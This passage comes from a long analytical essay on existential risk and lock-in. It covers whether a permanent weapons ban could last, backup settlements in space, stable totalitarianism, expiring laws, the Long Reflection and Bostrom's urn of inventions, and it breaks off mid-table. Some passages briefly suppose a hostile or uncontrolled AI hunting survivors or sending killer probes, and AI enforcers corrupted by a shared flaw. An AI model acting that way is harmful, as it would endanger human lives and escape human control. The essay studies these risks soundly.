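Fresh copies of the original judge would avoid much of this decay, because they would not have adapted to anything. But the rest of the institution would have to adapt. Its inspectors would need new instruments to detect new weapons, and its engineers would have to replace its software periodically. The original judge could check each replacement but might miss a mistake. If the institution rebuilt itself once a century, with a one-in-10,000 chance of corrupting its purpose each time, that purpose would have about a 37% chance of surviving a million years.

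Hanson also doubts that any one power will take over the world. The only route he finds remotely adequate is a single AI system very quickly becoming more capable than everyone else combined, and he thinks that unlikely. If he is right, a permanent ban would have to rely on treaties between rivals.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog *Cold Takes*, finds lock-in more plausible but is "far from confident" about it. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he argues that advanced technology could remove many of the usual causes of change, including death, natural disasters and governments' limited control over events. The cause most likely to remain is competition between societies. It might end if the first developer of advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend. Otherwise, the future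 might belong to whichever beings worked and fought hardest. A weapons ban would then be difficult to maintain, because any society that secretly broke it might gain an advantage.

Karnofsky nevertheless thinks that time favours lock-in, because a society can always lock something in later but may never get out once it has. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. But that state may not be safe, since extinction is also permanent. If each century brought a 1% chance of a lasting ban and a 2% chance of existential catastrophe, only about a third of civilisations would reach the ban first.

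### A single ban or a whole set of values

Much of the worry about lock-in concerns attempts to fix an entire vision of the good society in place. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent some errors that nobody can see yet. A weapons ban would leave almost everything else open, including how people govern themselves and what they believe. It would also make several steps of the argument easier.

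| Step | For a weapons ban | For a whole set of values |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the rule | Judges must recognise a weapon that could end civilisation | Judges must know what the founders valued in every part of life |
| Making reliable copies | Cheap | Cheap, though there is more to store |
| Finding loyal staff | Inspectors and enforcers | Everyone who holds real power |
| Consulting the original | Mainly when a new technology might be a weapon | Whenever society changes in an important way |
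| Holding off rivals | Enough power to stop any government or group from building the weapons | Enough power to stop any challenge to those values |

A narrow rule might also decay more slowly. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, Hanson writes that most software systems that avoid rot are either small, simple and in stable environments, or have owners who put enormous effort into redesigning them. The text of a weapons ban could be short and simple, but its environment would be stable only if people stopped inventing new kinds of weapon.

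A narrow rule helps least in the case in the last row of the table. A ban that binds every army needs enforcers who can overpower every army, and whoever controlled those enforcers could use them for other purposes. The founders could try to prevent this by building AI systems that refused any order unrelated to the ban. They would then have to decide whether anyone could ever change those systems.

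Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as change by democratic vote. These exceptions would let later generations correct a badly written ban, but also repeal a good one. With even a 1% chance of repeal per century, the ban would almost certainly not last a million years. A ban that nobody could repeal might last much longer, but nobody could correct a serious mistake in it.

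The enforcers would also have to reach everywhere people could build the weapons. Settlers who left for another star before the ban took effect could build the weapons there, and their descendants might bring them back.

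## The view that spreading into space makes survival secure

Settlers in space could undermine a worldwide weapons ban if they were beyond its reach, but they could also survive if everyone on Earth died. If people lived in many self-sufficient settlements, no single disaster would be likely to destroy them all, and the survivors could resettle any that were lost.

As Thorstad notes, Carl Sagan thought that survivors of the time of perils would have to settle space for "the most practical reason imaginable: staying alive". Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, has given the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) makes the strongest claim, arguing in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that without extensive space technology, natural disasters would end humanity long before the Earth became uninhabitable. Bunkers and food stores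 would help, but the Earth's biosphere is a single system, and he thinks one system is always more fragile than several. Some disasters, such as a collision with a black hole, would leave no refuge on Earth.

### The mathematics of backup settlements

Sandberg and Armstrong proved a theorem about backup copies that applies equally well to settlements. Suppose each settlement has a probability μ of perishing in any given period, independently of the others, and the survivors replace every lost settlement before the next period begins. With N settlements, the chance that all of them perish in the same period is μ^N. If N never changes, this is a constant hazard, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. If the number of settlements grows, the chance of surviving forever is:

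P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

Here N(t) is the number of settlements in period t. As long as there is always at least one settlement, P is above zero if the sum of μ^N(t) over all periods is finite. Sandberg and Armstrong show that very slow growth is enough, such as N(t) = log_a(t), the logarithm of time to base a, for any a between 1 and 1/μ.

By the rules of logarithms, μ raised to the power log_a(t) equals t raised to the power log_a(μ). Because a is less than 1/μ, log_a(μ) is less than −1. The chance of losing every settlement at once therefore falls faster than 1/t, and its sum over all time is finite. Rounding to whole settlements doesn't change the result. If a is 1/μ or more, the number of settlements grows too slowly for this sum to be finite.

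At a risk of 1% per century, a can be anything below 100. If a is 10, one settlement is enough for the first thousand years, two are enough until the year 10,000, and one more is needed each time the total time grows tenfold, so seven would be enough to reach a billion years. On this schedule, the chance of always having at least one surviving settlement is about 90%, and nearly all of the danger comes in the first thousand years, when there is only one.

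Adding a second settlement can also make permanent survival possible. If the risk to a single settlement falls as 1/t, its chance of surviving forever is zero. But the chance of losing two such settlements in the same period falls as 1/t², which is fast enough to leave a chance that this never happens.

The assumption that lost settlements are replaced quickly is important. Suppose there are five settlements, each with a 1% risk per century, and nobody can replace a lost one for a thousand years. The chance of losing all five in that time is about 1 in 125,000. With prompt replacement, the chance over the same period would be 1 in a billion.

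### Dangers that strike every settlement

The assumption that settlements fail independently matters even more. If each settlement has a 1% risk of destruction per century, the chance that five independent settlements are all destroyed in the same century is one in ten billion. Suppose there is also a common-mode risk, a danger that strikes all the settlements at once, of one in 10,000 per century. This is a million times larger than the risk of five separate disasters, so it makes up almost all of the total risk. A second settlement would still cut the total from about 1% to 0.02% per century, and a third would cut it to about 0.01%, but further settlements would barely reduce it. Humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years with either five settlements or five thousand. Without the common-mode risk, five settlements would give it a 99.9% chance of lasting a billion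 years.

Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks, which threaten all settlements at once, to dominate. Risks shared by only some settlements are less of a problem. If four-fifths of all settlements always survived or perished together, twenty settlements would be as safe as five independent ones, because the sixteen linked settlements would count as one. But if the risk to all settlements at once never falls towards zero, no number of settlements makes it possible to survive forever.

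The backup system can itself be a common-mode risk. If only Earth could build the ships needed to replace lost settlements, for example, losing Earth would eventually doom the rest. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest having several independent systems for finding and replacing lost copies, and adding more over time.

The table shows which dangers different settlements would probably share.

| Danger | Earth and Mars | Settlements around different stars |
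|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, eruptions, climate change | Independent | Independent |
| Local collapse | Independent if each settlement can make everything it needs | Independent on the same condition |
| Violent changes in the Sun | Shared | Independent, though an exploding star could harm its neighbours |
| Engineered disease | Travellers could carry it within months | A voyage of decades would probably reveal it |
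| Hostile AI | Signals arrive in minutes, ships in months | Signals take years, and armed probes could follow |
| War | Possible with foreseeable technology | Much slower and more expensive |
| A destructive ideology | Messages arrive in minutes | Messages arrive after years, but still arrive |

The dangers in the first row make up little of the risk that Ord and others fear. Thorstad concedes that settlements would greatly reduce natural risk and might help with climate change. But he thinks a superintelligent machine that had taken control of all life on Earth would probably also be able to defeat "a few stubborn Martian colonists", and that people who had killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen would probably be able to get it to Mars.

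His argument is stronger for AI than for disease. A hostile AI might hunt for survivors, but a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory would not. The journey to Mars takes months, longer than most infections stay hidden, and the settlers could refuse to let a ship land. A Martian settlement would therefore offer real protection against an accidental release, though much less against a group determined to kill everyone.

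Greater distance would give settlers more warning, but only of dangers that travel slower than light. Suppose a hostile fleet leaves for a settlement ten light years away at a tenth of the speed of light, and somebody sends a radio warning as it departs. The warning arrives after ten years and the fleet after a hundred, so the settlers have ninety years to prepare. If the fleet travels at 99% of the speed of light, they have about five weeks. If the danger is a laser beam or a message containing hostile software, it arrives as soon as any warning could.

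Settlers could protect themselves from hostile messages by switching off their receivers. But a reader of *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum essay criticising Thorstad, pointed out that an AI could still send an automated probe to kill them, which would be far easier than sending a human colony. The same reader doubted that most misaligned AI systems would hunt down small groups of survivors.

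### Whether settlement would come in time

Thorstad accepts that people scattered across many star systems might eventually be safe from some human-made dangers. But he argues that this won't happen for many millennia, too late to end the time of perils within a few centuries.

Forecasts of the first interstellar mission are somewhat more hopeful. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) cites a median Metaculus forecast of 2248, with at least a one-in-four chance that the mission leaves after 2500. At 20% risk per century, humanity would have about a 61% chance of reaching 2248. A mission launched that year would still need to reach another star and found a settlement that could survive without help from Earth.

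AGI could greatly shorten the time needed to settle other star systems. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. Each could carry an AGI and microscopic robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. The nearest settlements might then be only decades away, so Thorstad's timing objection is much weaker if AGI arrives soon and people can control it. But space settlement could not protect people from uncontrolled AGI, which Ord considers the largest danger, because they would need to solve that problem before they could spread so fast.

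Mars is closer, but it is a poor refuge. Stone notes that hardly any disaster confined to one planet would make the Earth less habitable than Mars already is. A bunker in Antarctica, where people could breathe the air outside, might therefore protect against many of the same disasters sooner and more cheaply. It would do less against an airborne danger or a global war.

### Whether the settlers would fight

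Some critics think settling space would make humanity less safe. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that it would give rival powers new reasons to fight and new weapons. A self-sufficient colony on Mars would grow apart from Earth, whose governments could no longer control it. Anyone able to move asteroids could also aim them at a planet.

*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a forum essay about asteroids and other small solar system bodies, replies that a civilisation with enough energy to redirect large asteroids would probably have more useful weapons. It adds that armed forces usually want to capture territory or destroy particular targets, not cause as much damage as possible. This makes asteroid warfare less likely, but the existence of better weapons does little to answer Deudney's broader worry.

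The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would evolve into many species with different religions and politics. With no government over them all, they would live in constant fear of one another and often fight. Ćirković answers that people will diversify just as much on Earth, where enemies are much easier to reach. He also thinks Torres treats all distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, which is no great obstacle to government. Between nearby stars they take years or decades, which Ćirković compares with the delays in ancient empires. Only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects that Torres fears. (Ancient empires did often lose their distant provinces, though.)

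Ćirković also expects digital minds to leave behind the aggression that natural selection gave humans. This is one of his weaker arguments, because competition between settlements could favour aggression again, as Karnofsky fears competition between societies might. He argues more convincingly that an attacker would have to bring everything across light years of empty space, while the defenders would have their whole industry at hand. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the attacker had come to take. Anyone who wanted resources could get them more easily from one of the galaxy's billions of undefended stars.

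MacAskill considers it plausible that star systems will be far easier to defend than to attack. Castles and later trenches gave defenders a similar advantage, but new weapons eventually overcame it. At technological maturity there would be no new weapons to invent, so an advantage that defenders held then could last indefinitely. It would also make the original division of the stars very hard to change. MacAskill states this conditionally and does not analyse how such a war would be fought.

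The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) discusses war between galaxies in an essay, although he warns that he is not a physicist. He imagines an attack on the Milky Way from Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. A laser powered by a whole galaxy could destroy a planet in a fraction of a second, without warning. But the attackers would see each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could still hit a star or planet, because its path is predictable, but they would almost certainly miss a habitat that had occasionally changed course at random.

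Missiles could steer towards moving targets, but the defenders would have time to see them coming. A small push from a laser would deflect a missile, and would take much less energy than launching it. An invasion fleet would do even worse, because it would have to carry fuel for braking and would be highly visible for thousands of years while it slowed down.

Millidge concludes that defenders have a strong advantage between galaxies but only a small one between neighbouring star systems, where an attacker ten light years away would be aiming with information only twenty years out of date. Even the small advantage depends on defenders having left their planets for billions of scattered, moving habitats. Wiblin stresses in a talk on Millidge's analysis that people who stay clustered around the Earth, Mars or a single star remain extremely vulnerable to an advanced attacker. This supports a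 narrower claim than MacAskill's: a population may be easy to defend, but only if it is scattered rather than concentrated on a planet.

The first stage of settlement could be the most dangerous. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, an article in a US Air Force journal, Goodman argues that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking currently favour attackers in space. He thinks the US Space Force could offset this by concentrating on defensive technology and tactics and sharing more information. If he is right, space settlement would make war more likely until people were far enough apart for distance to protect them.

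### Dangers that could cross the galaxy

Stone worries about catastrophes that no distance within the galaxy would stop. One is a swarm of armed probes that copy themselves using whatever material they find. Another is vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone guesses there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible and thinks nothing could defend against it.

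If even one settlement could start such a catastrophe, every new settlement would add to the danger. If 100 million independent star systems each had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting one, the total risk would be almost 10% per century. Ord, commenting on Stone's essay, pointed out that settling more places could therefore reduce the total risk at first and later increase it. In the next table, each settlement has a 1% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the others too.

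| Settlements | Chance that all perish separately | Chance that one destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0002% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0004% |
| 5 | practically 0 | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 63% | 63% |

In this example, three settlements are safest, and a million are far more dangerous than one. The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on galaxy-wide catastrophes being possible. Ćirković considers a galaxy-destroying weapon an unreasonable speculation. Tearing the Milky Way's stars apart would take the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. This is a good objection to a weapon that must supply all its own energy, but it doesn't rule out probes that gather energy as they spread, or vacuum decay, which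 would need only a trigger. Ćirković dismisses vacuum decay separately, because physicists don't know whether empty space is unstable.

The danger from probes depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Stone expects attack to win, because probes could study a settlement's defences and redesign themselves to defeat them. He points out that nuclear weapons could destroy a country within an hour, even if it took centuries to build. But settlements that had already built defences around their stars could redesign those defences too, and would have far more energy than the first few probes to arrive. Probes that multiplied unnoticed in an empty region would be a greater threat.

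On the longest timescales, the expansion of the universe will carry distant groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. Even vacuum decay could not then spread between them, so their risks would be independent. But no group could resettle another that had died out, or found settlements beyond its own borders. Sandberg and Armstrong's theorem requires the number of independent copies to keep growing, and it no longer could. If each group kept facing even a small constant risk, all of them would eventually die out.

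Before then, settlements could reduce the danger by limiting what each of them can do. Ord suggests that most settlements might have no people, or have people living in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. Stone wants the first interstellar mission to wait until there is a system of government that can detect and stop every attempt to start a galaxy-wide catastrophe. One reader replied that superintelligent AI would probably govern any civilisation able to reach the stars. Stone answered that a mission might leave before such AI existed, although faster ships could probably catch up later.

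Such a government would reduce the independence that made many settlements safer than one. If every settlement relied on copies of the same AI to prevent disaster, a flaw in that AI would put every settlement at risk, and settlers would carry the flaw to each new star.

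## The view that lock-in is itself a danger

A government able to stop every dangerous experiment in the galaxy could probably also stop anyone from replacing it. If it ruled cruelly, its subjects would be safe from extinction but would have no way to escape its rule. Ord calls this a "world in chains" and counts it as an existential catastrophe because it is inescapable. An institution that kept extinction risk near zero could therefore still be an existential catastrophe.

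In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes three kinds of permanent dystopia. In the first, a small group forces it on everyone else. In the second, nobody wants it, but people can't coordinate to change it. In the third, people like it, even though it falls far short of what they could have had. The third might be the hardest to escape, because nobody would try to.

Some doubt that any regime could last so long. Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, says she has a strong intuition that the effects of human actions usually fade over centuries, although she is unsure whether to trust it once AI is far more advanced. But if nothing people build can last, a permanent safety institution is impossible too, so anyone who hopes for one has to take the possibility of permanent tyranny seriously.

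### Caplan on stable totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the danger of a totalitarian world government in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In extracts from the chapter he posted on Econlib (2005), an economics site, he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell in under thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

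He thinks their main weakness was succession. A regime lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last, and rising officials who see freer and richer countries tend to lose faith. The regime could keep them ignorant of the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would escape this dilemma, because it would have no rivals and its officials would have nothing to compare it with. It would also face no foreign armies like those that ended Hitler's rule.

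Technology could solve the succession problem in other ways. Leaders might live much longer, or hand their work to loyal AI systems. In *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan quotes a passage of his own in which he imagines a ruling party that uses genetic tests to exclude people inclined to think critically, or a state that breeds loyal citizens and raises them in its own orphanages.

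Longer lives alone might not extend dictatorships much. Finnveden and colleagues, in their Forethought report, cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most lose power for other reasons. But that average may be a poor guide to the most secure dictators, such as Stalin and Mao, who ruled until they died.

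Caplan's readers disagreed about whether a world government would be unusually prone to tyranny. One, Herb Kahler, argued that despots justify their power by pointing to foreign enemies, which a world government would lack. Another replied that governments already ignore the limits in their constitutions, and would ignore them more readily if nobody could leave. Kahler's point is weaker for a world government created to prevent extinction, because it could always point to the threat of a hidden terrorist with a pathogen.

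In 2008, as he reported on Econlib, Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. That is about 0.5% per century. In a world that had cut its extinction risk to 0.1% per century, such a government would be five times as likely as extinction. (A thousand-year tyranny is not an existential catastrophe if people eventually escape and recover, so the chance of a permanent one should be lower.)

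Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for world government, and that unification might be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent. This judgment depends on how large those dangers are, and nuclear war was the only other risk in the book that gave him pause. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) is much more pessimistic, extrapolating from past technology. Tools that are more powerful for good purposes are usually more powerful for bad ones too, so he expects that if progress continues for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. If Huemer is right, refusing to unify could lead to that destruction.

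Many safeguards don't require a world government. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that asteroid researchers were asking only for a few tens of millions of dollars' worth of telescopes and computers. Cleaning indoor air doesn't require global policing either. Caplan's warning applies mainly to dangers that people can prevent only by controlling everyone.

### The Strong World Government example

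William MacAskill and Guive Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case in which reducing the risk of extinction would lock in a lasting harm. In this case, small terrorist groups can kill everyone on Earth with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

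Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb, which he calls Maxipok: maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. A loss of 5% is far too small to count as one, so anyone who followed the rule would form the government. MacAskill and Assadi think this would be a mistake. They calculate the effect of a decision on the expected value of the future as:

change in value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

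P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if people avoid catastrophe. The subscript 0 means without the government, and 1 means with it. Suppose bioterrorism is the only danger and the future is worth 100 without the government. The added safety is then worth 0.01 × 100 = 1, but the lower quality of life subtracts 5, so the government makes the future worse by 4.

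Maxipok could still hold despite this example if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly perfect, since no government could then make a good future slightly worse. MacAskill and Assadi find that implausible. A permanent dictator could make the world anything from dreadful to wonderful, depending on what the dictator wanted. Groups with different values might also divide up space, so that some regions went well and others badly.

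Their arithmetic is right, but it counts the danger for only one century while counting the loss under the government for ever. Terrorists who could build the weapons in 2090 could probably still build them in 2190. Suppose the 1% risk returns every century and all other existential risks add up to 0.1% per century. In Ord's constant-risk model, the future is then worth about 90 centuries like this one. With the government, only the 0.1% risk remains. Humanity could then expect another 999 centuries, each worth 95% as much, for a total of about 950, which is more than ten times the value without the government.

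The table shows how the comparison changes if the bioweapon danger ends after a certain time, perhaps because defences improve.

| How long the 1% danger lasts | Value without the government, in centuries | Value with a permanent government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 989 | 949 |
| 5 centuries | 950 | 949 |
| 10 centuries | 904 | 949 |
| 50 centuries | 613 | 949 |
| For ever | 90 | 949 |

The two choices are almost equal if the danger lasts five centuries, because a 1% risk per century over that time does about as much expected damage as a permanent 5% loss. Anyone who rejects the government should therefore have a reason to expect the danger to end sooner than that.

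The case for the government also depends on how large the other dangers are. If they added up to 20% per century, the future would be worth about 3.8 centuries with or without the government, since something else would soon kill everyone. The government could also become a permanent and worthless tyranny. If the chance of that were more than about 0.95% per century, the government would do more harm than good even against a danger that lasted for ever.

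Most of the loss comes from the government being permanent. If the danger lasts one century and the government then dissolves, the future is worth about 999 centuries, compared with 989 without the government and 949 with a permanent one. The case for a temporary government therefore depends on how likely it is to refuse to dissolve. If a government that stayed would keep reducing the future's value by 5%, forming it is worthwhile only if the chance of refusal is below about one in five. If it would become a worthless tyranny, the chance must be below about 1%.

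### Firm on safety, open on values

Several proposals aim to keep the safety without the permanent control. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that can be changed only by routes such as voting or moral reflection, but this would still let voters repeal the ban on bioweapons. A more careful design would protect a short list of safety rules from ordinary votes and leave everything else open to change.

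In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy as the way to govern the far future. They don't propose such a division, but their argument provides a good reason for it. They argue that democracy is valuable largely because it corrects errors. Voters don't need to know which policy is best, only that things are going badly and that they can remove the people in charge. This works for taxes, schools and most moral questions, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to vote.

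The founders could protect the safety rules by requiring very large majorities to change them, or by building AI enforcers that refused to allow the weapons whatever later voters decided. It is harder to ensure that the enforcers don't themselves endanger later generations. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having several branches of government oversee it.

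Dividing power this way can weaken the safety rules if the founders do it badly. Suppose five independent bodies control the enforcers, and each has a 1% chance per century of becoming corrupt. If any one of them could block a raid on an illegal laboratory, the chance that a corrupt body could block one would be 4.9% per century. If any three could order the enforcers to act, at least three would have to become corrupt in the same century before they could block a raid or seize power, and the chance of that is about one in 100,000. But if all five relied on the same AI model, a single flaw in it could corrupt them together.

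Even the open part of such a system would need some fixed rules. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI systems may be cheap to copy and that their makers could give them particular political views. If each had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could decide the election. They suggest capping the share of votes that AI systems hold, or restricting how AI systems reproduce, and expect that many such rules would have to be protected from change by ordinary majorities. Later generations could then change almost any law, but would find it hard to change the rules about who counts as a voter.

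### Laws that expire

Another way to keep decisions open is to give them an end date. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill proposes that any major new law or institution should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew it. The period could also depend on how much computation AI systems had done, since AI might pack decades of change into a single year. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years.

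MacAskill cites as a success Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. An expiry date might likewise help rival powers agree on a safety institution that none of them would accept permanently.

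A ban on dangerous weapons that must be renewed every 20 years would go through 50 votes in a thousand years. If each vote has a 1% chance of failing, the ban has about a 61% chance of passing all of them. Suppose the world without the ban faced a 20% risk of existential catastrophe per century, and people restored the ban at the next vote after a lapse. Each lapse would then have only about a 4% chance of ending in catastrophe, and lapses would add about 0.2% per century to existential risk. That is much lower than the risk without the ban, but at that rate humanity would still be unlikely to last a million years.

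The founders could reverse the default, so that the ban continued unless a vote ended it. The protection would then survive neglect or a deadlocked parliament, but the protectors would benefit from preventing votes.

An end date also does little to constrain an institution that commands every army. Jefferson wrote that enforcing a law past its term would be "an act of force and not of right", but such an institution might be able to continue by force alone. For the end date to hold, someone outside the institution would need the power to stop it, or its AI enforcers would have to stop obeying it automatically on that date. In either case, people would also have to trust whoever counted the votes for renewal.

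MacAskill recommends temporary commitments most strongly where people don't yet know the right decision, such as which rights to give AI systems. Temporary commitments suit such questions better than they suit weapons bans, because people can reconsider AI rights after a law lapses, while the lapse of a weapons ban might lead to human extinction.

### Temporary bans on claiming space

Settling other stars could be especially hard to undo if defenders have the advantage in space, because the first owners could then keep what they took. MacAskill and Assadi therefore suggest a temporary ban on settling beyond the Earth or acquiring resources there. MacAskill's earlier essay offers milder versions, in which governments could require international approval for large claims, agree on restrictions that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's, or allow missions beyond the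 solar system only for science.

Goldstein and Salib think people can worry less about who takes an early lead. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade can move property to whoever values it most, and democracies can break up companies that grow too powerful. This is more reassuring about owners who want to get rich than about a dictator or religious movement that wants to fill a thousand star systems with one kind of society and would never sell them.

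A ban on claiming space would have to be more reliable than most laws while it lasted. If a weapons ban fails for five years, people may be able to restore it before anyone uses the weapons. But a ship that has left for another star at close to the speed of light would be almost impossible to recall, so a single violation could determine a star system's future. The ban would also keep humanity in one place, without the protection that distant settlements could offer.

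When the ban was due to end, its enforcers would be a danger too. They would control the launch sites and know how to stop everyone else's ships, so they would be ideally placed to claim the stars for themselves. Countries could reduce this danger by sharing control of the launch sites, so that none could leave without the others' consent. But any country that wanted the ban to continue could then prevent it from ever ending.

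### A long reflection

The most ambitious way to delay permanent choices is Ord's proposed Long Reflection. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes MacAskill's description of it as a time when people have already cut extinction risk "to basically zero". Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, cites proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years.

Hanson objects that ordinary life constantly produces practically irreversible changes, as many small choices about work, families and technology add up within a few decades. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People might also come to see a static world as the proper one. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

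Goldstein and Salib raise a similar difficulty about growth. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries, and they doubt that people could spend those centuries preparing for radical change without first blocking it. They also ask what supporters of the reflection want to add if it is just the debate that free societies already have.

A narrower reflection would answer part of this. People could allow growth and new customs while forbidding only a few drastic steps, such as launching ships to other stars or giving one group permanent military control. This approach would need much less enforcement than a static world, but it would leave much more time for values to drift in ways nobody chose.

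*steven0461's Shortform Feed* doubts that even an AI-run regime could protect reflection without steering it. Someone might complain that they have too little influence because they hate posting on Facebook. If the regime corrects for this and countless similar distortions, it largely decides the outcome itself, and the public debate is just for show. If it ignores them, people who are good at attracting attention may shape the whole future. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a perfectly fair debate, but a regime that prevented only violence and fraud would face it much less often.

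AI could also make the reflection much shorter. Goldstein and Salib consider an AI system that does the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. People would have to decide whether to obey its conclusions or treat them as advice. Having to obey would make one machine's judgment permanent, but people who were free to refuse might reject conclusions that seemed strange to them, even correct ones.

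Another advantage of a short reflection is that its temporary rules have less time to become permanent. If the chance of that were 1% per century, people would have about a 90% chance of avoiding it for a thousand years but practically none for a million. A million-year reflection would therefore need protectors who were almost certain never to seize control, as well as a very low risk of extinction.

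### Why openness needs protection too

Refusing to make anything permanent would not be enough to prevent lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues argue that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever being locked in. Suppose an open society made no permanent commitments and faced a 1% chance each century of somebody establishing an inescapable tyranny. It would have about a 37% chance of staying open for ten thousand years, and almost no chance of staying open for a million. As with extinction, the risk per century would have to keep falling quickly for the society to have any chance of staying open for ever.

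People who want to keep the future open therefore need at least one lasting rule, that nobody may take permanent control. That rule would need protectors, who might break it themselves. But it is narrower than most values people might want to lock in, and it would let later generations change their religion, their economy and most of their laws.

Goldstein and Salib think that liberal democracy already provides this protection through elections, separated powers and individual rights. They point out that Finnveden and colleagues' argument depends on a dominant institution, and that none has ever existed. They also doubt that people in free societies would agree to create one. But MacAskill and Assadi describe a route to permanence without world domination, in which several groups divide up space and each keeps its territory indefinitely. People born under a bad regime might still never escape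 it.

Keeping power divided can protect openness, because independent rivals can expose a tyranny's failures, shelter its refugees and defeat it in war. But rivals can also race to build more dangerous weapons, and a world government could prevent such a race. If the world needs several independent powers to prevent permanent tyranny, those powers must find a way to control such weapons without merging into one.

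## Whether dangerous technologies ever stop arriving

How long rival powers would have to keep dangerous weapons under control depends partly on whether people keep inventing new ones. Sceptics expect they will, and argue that if new technology has made existential risk high today, the more powerful technology of later centuries should make it higher still. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the risk can fall, but they grant that hoping for this may seem naive to anyone who thinks technology has raised the risk so far.

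A rising trend alone does not prove the sceptics right, because technology also produces vaccines and better ways to detect disease. The sceptics need a reason to think that destructive technologies will at some point outpace protective ones, and Bostrom has offered one.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution.

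An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. In his main example, physics is different, and anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have tried to keep this secret, but other physicists would soon have discovered it. No government could confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Some people would destroy cities for revenge, for ransom or out of curiosity.

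Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes, and there is no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

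Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Civilisation could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low. Bostrom mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe but does not defend it. He considers even the weaker version an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

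He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Bostrom's label | How the disaster happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
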